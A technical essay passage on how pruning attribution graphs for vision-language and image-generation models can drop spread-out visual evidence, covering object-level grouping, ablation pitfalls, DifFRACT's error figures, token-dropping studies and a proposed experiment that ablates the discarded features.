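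One solution is to divide a mixed token's contribution among regions in proportion to the area each covers. If a token contributes 0.4 and the otter covers three quarters of its square, 0.3 goes to the otter and 0.1 to the water. This preserves the total but assumes that the evidence is spread evenly over the square, which may not be true if, for example, the decisive whisker is in one corner. Keeping mixed tokens in a separate group avoids this assumption. Even a token that lies entirely within the otter may contain information from elsewhere, because the encoder mixes information between patches. A mask can't assign tokens to objects at all for connectors such as the one in Idefics2, whose tokens have no fixed place in the image.

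Objects can also overlap, as when a person holds a cup in front of their chest. If the tokens in the overlap count towards both the person and the cup, a contribution of 0.4 from those tokens enters the graph as 0.8. Separate groups for "person only", "cup only" and "both" avoid this double counting. Three overlapping masks can produce up to seven such groups, plus the background, although several would be empty in most photographs.

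Groups can also be nested, since the otter's whiskers are part of its face and its face is part of the otter. A reader can then start with the whole animal and split it into its parts only when the absolute total is much larger than the signed total, or when an ablation gives an unexpected result.

### Relations between objects

Some answers depend on more than one object. To answer "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", the model has to combine information about the door and the bed. Merging all the door's tokens into one node removes the door's position, which is needed for the answer. An object node should therefore include at least the object's coordinates, and preferably a map of the contributions from its tokens.

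The model may also combine information about objects outside the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues found that information about relations between objects usually reaches the answer through the question tokens. In an object-level graph, the door and the bed might each have an edge to the question but none to each other, and the feature that compares their positions would be in the text part of the graph.

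Ablating one object at a time can be misleading when the answer depends on comparing two objects. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and guessing would give it 0.5. Removing the door, the bed or both lowers the probability to 0.5. The separate drops add up to 0.8, but the joint drop is only 0.4, because the comparison fails if either object is missing.

The reverse happens when two objects provide the same evidence. If a photograph shows two otters, removing either one may leave the answer "otter" unchanged, while removing both changes it. Testing them separately would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Testing every object and every pair solves this for small scenes, and six objects would need only 6 + 15 = 21 ablations. These tests would still miss evidence shared by three or more objects, as in a flock where any one bird is enough to produce the answer "bird".

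## What is lost when weak paths are discarded

Pruning can remove much of the visual evidence from a graph even when each deleted node looks unimportant. Suppose 205 features feed an output directly. One text feature accounts for 40% of the influence on that output. Four image features for whole objects account for 5% each, and 200 image features at different patches account for 0.2% each. Together, the patch features account for 40%, as much as the text feature.

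The table shows what remains under different rules. The merging row assumes that all 200 patch features are copies of one feature, such as "wet fur".

| Rule | Patch features kept | Object features kept | Influence kept | Text feature's share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 200 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| One 80% threshold | 100 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Separate 80% thresholds for image and text | 140 | 4 | 88% | 45% |
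| Merging the patch features, then one 80% threshold | 200, as one node | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Cap of 50 features | 45 | 4 | 69% | 58% |
| Cap of 50 features, then one 80% threshold | 0 | 4 | 60% | 67% |

With a single threshold, the text and object features cover 60%, and 100 patch features supply the other 20%. The patch features are tied, so which 100 are kept is arbitrary. In a real graph, tiny differences in weight would decide which patches survive, and ablations of FLUX.1 have shown that the ranking is least reliable among weak features.

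With separate thresholds, the image features that are kept must cover 80% of the image features' 60% share, which is 48% of the total. The four object features supply 20%, and 140 patch features supply the other 28%. Merging the patch features into one node keeps all their evidence, but that node and the text feature then reach the threshold without the object features, so the rule deletes all four.

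A cap limits the number of features explored rather than their total influence. With a cap of 50, the search explores the five strong features and 45 patch features, which together carry 69% of the influence. If the threshold then applies only to the explored features, the graph has to keep 80% of that 69%, or about 55%, and the text and object features provide that without any patch features. DifFRACT also applies the cap before the threshold, but its separate thresholds would keep 16 patch features, and its truncation-error nodes would still show the contribution of the 155 that the search never explored.

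Every pruning rule increases the text feature's share of the remaining influence. A reader of the smallest graph would conclude that the model relied mostly on the text, although 60% of the influence came from the image.

### How much DifFRACT's pruning removed

The percentages in that example are invented, but Mazur and colleagues measured the losses in their 86 graphs of FLUX.1. Apart from a constant, a target feature's input must equal the sum of its incoming edges. The attribution error is the gap between that input and the sum of the edges still in the graph, as a percentage of the input. Pruning raised the mean error from 7.86% to 12.38% for image targets and from 5.14% to 9.13% for text targets. These increases are small given that pruning deleted about 94% of the edges in a typical image graph. The worst graphs had errors of around 30% after pruning.

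Pruning can also reduce the error. Suppose a target's input is 10, but the edges add up to 10.8 because the search dropped small negative ones. If pruning then removes positive edges that total 0.5, the error falls from 8% to 3%, although the graph explains less than before. Mazur and colleagues treat such improvements as an artefact of the measure.

They also divided each target's input among the parts of the pruned graph. The table gives mean shares.

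| Where the target's input went | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Input nodes | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Removed by the minimum edge weight during the search | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

For image targets, the error nodes hold about seven times as much as pruning removed. If most of that is reconstruction error, better transcoders would improve the graphs far more than looser thresholds would. This reading has some support, since the transcoders that Mazur and colleagues trained for FLUX.1[dev] with the same recipe left 4% to 23% of the variance in image MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 0.1% to 2.9% for text.

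The 30.1% also includes an unknown amount of truncation error from weak paths that the search discarded to save computation. The 4.4% is therefore only part of the loss from discarding weak paths.

The minimum edge weight of 0.001 removed more from image graphs than pruning did, and the share it removed was about ten times larger for image graphs than for text graphs. A merged image edge combines roughly five contributions from separate positions, while a merged text edge combines three, so more of the image's contributions fall below the minimum. For example, a contribution of 0.004 survives if it comes from one position but disappears if five patches supply 0.0008 each. The share removed from image graphs is the closest thing to a direct measurement of visual evidence lost because it was spread out.

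Pruning added even less to the error on the two other image generators, raising it from 25.1% to 27.7% for FLUX.1[dev] and from 60.6% to 62.3% for SD3.5-medium. Mazur and colleagues attribute most of the high starting values to targets with weak inputs, where a small missing amount is a large percentage.

### What a sum into one feature cannot show

The pruning loss can be small even when the deleted paths mattered, because positive and negative shares cancel. Deleting edges with shares of +10 and −9, for example, counts as a loss of only 1. Merging can cause the same cancellation.

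The sum also covers only the edges that end at the target. Suppose an "otter" feature gets its whole input of 5 from a "fur" feature, which gets all its input from 100 patch features. If pruning deletes the patch features, the edge from "fur" to "otter" still has a weight of 5. The attribution error and the pruning loss are both zero, but the graph no longer contains any evidence from the photograph. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score would reveal the problem, because it follows paths back to the input.

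These sums also describe a linear model with fixed attention, so they can't show what the original model would do without the deleted features.

### The missing feature for six

The photograph of the six-fingered hand is an example of this uncertainty. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six in the graph, but they found features for the number 2 in the upper layers, perhaps because hands come in pairs.

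Yang and colleagues explain the error in two slightly different ways. In the main text, they attribute it to both the vision encoder, which emphasises generic hands, and the language model, which amplifies the association between hands and five until it overrides any counting. In the supplement, they favour an explanation based on the encoder alone, because the graph for an addition problem contained a feature for groups of three but the graph for the hand contained nothing similar.

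A feature for six can be absent from the graph for at least three reasons:

- The image tokens contained no usable information about a sixth finger.
- The information was there, but the transcoders had no feature for it, or the feature wasn't among the 48 strongest at its position.
- The feature was active, but the search or the pruning left it out.

The ranking makes the last possibility more likely than it may sound, because it weights influence by the probability of each output token. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.1%, a feature's influence through "6" is at most 0.001, however strongly the feature is active. Unless the feature also lowers the logit for "5", it ranks near the bottom. A graph built to explain why the model answered "5" is therefore badly suited to showing outweighed evidence for "6".

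The best evidence against a strong hidden feature is Yang and colleagues' report that the logit for "6" was no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. A feature that contributed to "6" should have raised its logit above the others, unless something else suppressed it. The main text proposes roughly this kind of suppression.

A researcher could check for a hidden feature without computing another graph. They could use pictures of six apples, six cars and six birds to find which transcoder features respond to six objects, then look for those features in the raw activations for the hand, before any search or pruning. If the features were active, the graph left them out. If they weren't, a test like the one in *Grid2Matrix* could show whether the encoder had represented the sixth finger. Alternatively, the researcher could compute a graph for the difference between the logits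 for "5" and "6", so that evidence for either answer would count.

### Weak heads that work together

Some parts of a model score low because they matter mainly in combination. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in GPT-2 Small, on the task in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana. Some heads copy a name from the sentence into the answer. Others, the S-inhibition heads, stop them from copying the repeated name, "Kristi". No single S-inhibition head has a large effect, so edge attribution patching gives each a low score. At a sparsity of about 94%, the method failed to recover all of them.

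Gu and colleagues combined two existing methods to keep these heads:

1. Score all the edges with edge attribution patching, which takes seconds.
2. Remove only the edges with very low scores, so that weak edges which might cooperate survive.
3. Use the scores as starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, and train the masks on the edges that remain. Training considers the edges together rather than one at a time.

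The finished circuit contained four S-inhibition heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8. The table compares the methods at the same sparsity. Gu and colleagues calculated accuracy against a manually discovered circuit.

| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 69.8% | not given | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 77.2% | 0.190 | 49 min |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 0.188 | 26 min |

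The study covers one task in one small text model, and Gu and colleagues did not tune the threshold for the first cut. They also did not isolate the effect of the four heads, so another difference between the circuits could explain the gain in accuracy over edge attribution patching.

The result applies only partly to attribution graphs. Influence adds up shares of input instead of estimating the effect of removing one edge, so two features that can replace each other both keep their shares. But an attribution graph would still omit the role of the S-inhibition heads, because they work by changing where other heads attend, and the graph holds attention patterns fixed.

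The order of the cuts does carry over. For a photograph, that would mean keeping weak patch features through a loose first cut, then testing them together by region before deciding which to delete.

### How much evidence lies in an object's own tokens

Whether real graphs resemble the 205-feature example depends on how widely a model spreads its visual evidence. One way to test this is object-token ablation. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) first masked an object with noise and kept only images in which the model could no longer identify it, which excluded cases where the surroundings alone were enough. It then restored the object, replaced the image tokens that covered it with an average token, and counted how many correct identifications became wrong. Replacing the object's tokens caused a significant number of errors.

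*GeoLLaVA-8K* (2025) reports a similar experiment with LLaVA-1.5 on aerial and satellite images. Removing an average of 26.5 object tokens per image, fewer than one in 20, made 34.9% of correct identifications wrong in one test and 24.8% in another. Removing a comparable number of random tokens caused fewer errors. An object's own tokens therefore matter more than random ones, but roughly two thirds to three quarters of the identifications stayed correct without them.

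In those cases, the model must have relied on information elsewhere. Some may have come from neighbouring tokens, since the encoder mixes patches, and some from context, as when a harbour suggests ships. Some may also have come from patches with unusually long vectors, which often hold information about the whole image. Removing 3.6 of these per image made 18.1% and 9.7% of identifications wrong, around three to four times as much damage per token as removing the object's own tokens. A graph that kept only nodes on the object would leave out this evidence, as would a region mask drawn around the object.

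*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five levels of random token removal, which ignores what each token contains. At the highest level, LLaVA 7B's accuracy at naming objects fell from 58.1% to 55.4%, a relative loss of about 5%, while its accuracy at locating them fell from 35.3% to 30.4%, a relative loss of about 14%. InternVL3.5 8B lost only 0.7 percentage points at naming. Many tokens seem to carry enough information to name an object, whereas locating it precisely seems to depend more on particular tokens.

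### Dropping image tokens for speed

Much more evidence comes from engineers who delete image tokens to make models faster, and their results differ greatly by task. The table includes the random removals for comparison. Its rows cover different models and different amounts of removal, so only rows for the same model are directly comparable.

| Task | Model | Image tokens removed | Score before | Score after |
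|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | LLaVA 7B | Highest random level | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Locating objects | LLaVA 7B | Highest random level | 35.3 | 30.4 |
| Spatial relations | Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 88.9 | 87.2 to 88.5 |
| Science questions | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78% | 91.3 | 80.7 |
| Reading text | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78% | 49.7 | 24.9 |

The Qwen figures are from *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (2026), which compared five ways of choosing the tokens. All five preserved at least 96% of the model's average accuracy. None of these studies gives separate results for counting, the task in the six-finger case.

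The last two rows are from *S$^2$Prune* (2026) and use an older method called FastV. When FastV kept only 40 of the 729 tokens, its score fell to 8.0 on reading text but was still 75.8 on science questions. The choice of tokens also matters much more for reading text. With 160 tokens, the paper's own method scored 41.7 on reading text and FastV scored 24.9, a gap of 16.8 points, compared with 6.8 points on science questions.

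*Bifocal* (2026) compared ten methods for choosing which image tokens to keep, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 14 benchmarks. On general questions about images, even a random selection of tokens preserved most of the model's performance. Methods that used only the image kept largely different regions from methods guided by the question. The model was better at reading text with the image-only methods, and better at finding the object that a phrase described with the question-guided ones.

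The layer after which the image is no longer useful also depends on the task. According to *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on science questions when all the image tokens were deleted at layer 20 of 28, and best on reading text when they were deleted around layer 27. A graph that left out the late image positions would therefore work for some questions but give worse results on others.

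These patterns suggest that pruning a graph can go wrong in two ways. If almost any selection of tokens is enough for the model to name an otter, the evidence is probably repeated across many patches. Each copy then has little influence, as in the 205-feature example, so pruning makes the image look less important than it was, though the graph may still identify the right features. When the answer is one digit on a sign, the evidence may lie in two or three irreplaceable tokens. Each should have more influence, so it is more likely to survive pruning, but if the search misses these tokens, the explanation is wrong.

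The evidence from dropping tokens is indirect because dropping a token changes the model's input from some layer onward, whereas pruning a graph changes only the description of the model. When a token is dropped, the remaining tokens receive the attention it would have had. Dropping a token also removes all its features, strong and weak, while pruning can delete one feature at a position and keep another.

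A benchmark score can hold up after paths are removed because the question was answerable without the picture, which is likely for some science questions, or because the model switched to other evidence, as Qwen3-VL did in the knockout experiments.

### The case for pruning

The main argument for pruning is that a few paths usually carry most of the influence. In DifFRACT's graphs, deleting most of the edges changed the target's explained input by only 4% to 6% on average. Damianos and colleagues likewise found that grounded words in captions depended on small regions of the picture, although they showed this only through examples. A complete graph with 418,000 features is too large for a reader to use, but a pruned one can still suggest which features to test.

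Interventions often support the ranking. In a study of reflections in FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two features whose direct contributions were about 1% of the strongest source's, using the same strength that had removed reflections. None of the 85 images changed.

There is also stronger evidence from component circuits. Nikankin and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing everything outside a circuit at once, and their circuits for visual tasks passed the test with at most a fifth of the model's components. But their nodes were heads and neurons rather than transcoder features.

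Most interventions on feature graphs, including the swap of Mars and Earth features, test only the nodes that survived pruning. The control with reflections did test low-ranked features, but only two. In the 205-feature example, removing two patch features would change the input to the output node by 0.4%, which an experimenter could easily miss. Removing all 100 patch features that a single threshold discards would change it by 20%.

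A weak edge can also point to something real. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a "blue" feature contained a few "red" features whose contributions were 10 to 100 times weaker than the strongest ones. A slightly stricter threshold would have removed them. Mazur and colleagues suspected that these features made colours sometimes leak from one object to another. When they amplified the features on 16 similar prompts, the blue object turned red in 25% of images, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%. This shows that the features can change colours when strongly amplified, but not that they did so at their normal strength.

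### Ablating everything that was discarded

The most direct test of a pruned graph is to ablate all the discarded features together in the original model. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mazur and colleagues report such a test. DifFRACT's faithfulness test removes only highly influential features, one at a time.

The closest result for feature graphs comes from text. In Parekh's patching experiment, the nodes kept under every pruning setting had only 57% of the effect of all the nodes kept under at least one. So the nodes that some settings discarded seem to account for a substantial part of the effect, at least on the 20 prompts tested.

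For a photograph, setting all the discarded features to zero would be too crude. A pruned graph can leave out over 99% of the features active on an image, and removing them all would disrupt the model whether or not they carried evidence for the answer. A better method would replace their activations with values from a matched picture, such as the same stretch of water without the otter. This would mainly remove the evidence for the otter, while features for the water would change little.

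The experiment would run as follows:

1. Record every active feature for both pictures, before any search or pruning.
2. Divide the features into those in the pruned graph, those that pruning deleted and those that the search never explored.
3. Run the original model on the otter picture, and give all the discarded features their values from the picture without the otter. Leave the features in the graph free to respond.
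4. Repeat with only the kept features replaced, then with both groups replaced.
5. As a control, replace random sets of features whose values differ by the same total amount between the two pictures.

Suppose the probability of "otter" is 0.9 normally and 0.1 when both the kept and the discarded features are replaced. If replacing only the discarded features lowers it to 0.85, the graph contains nearly all the evidence needed for the answer. If it falls to 0.4, pruning or the cap removed something essential, and replacing the features removed by each separately would show which was responsible.

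Replacing only the kept features tests for redundancy. If the probability of the answer stays at 0.8, the discarded features can produce it almost by themselves. The graph would then include one sufficient route and omit another. This is likely if many patches of fur carry the same evidence.

The transcoders' reconstruction errors need a separate condition, because if they keep their values from the otter picture, they may carry enough information about the otter to preserve the answer. Replacing only the errors would show how much the answer depends on computation that the transcoders missed. Comparing that drop with the drop from replacing the discarded features would indicate whether a particular graph would gain more from better transcoders or from less pruning. Each condition needs only one forward pass, which adds very little to the compute needed for the graph.
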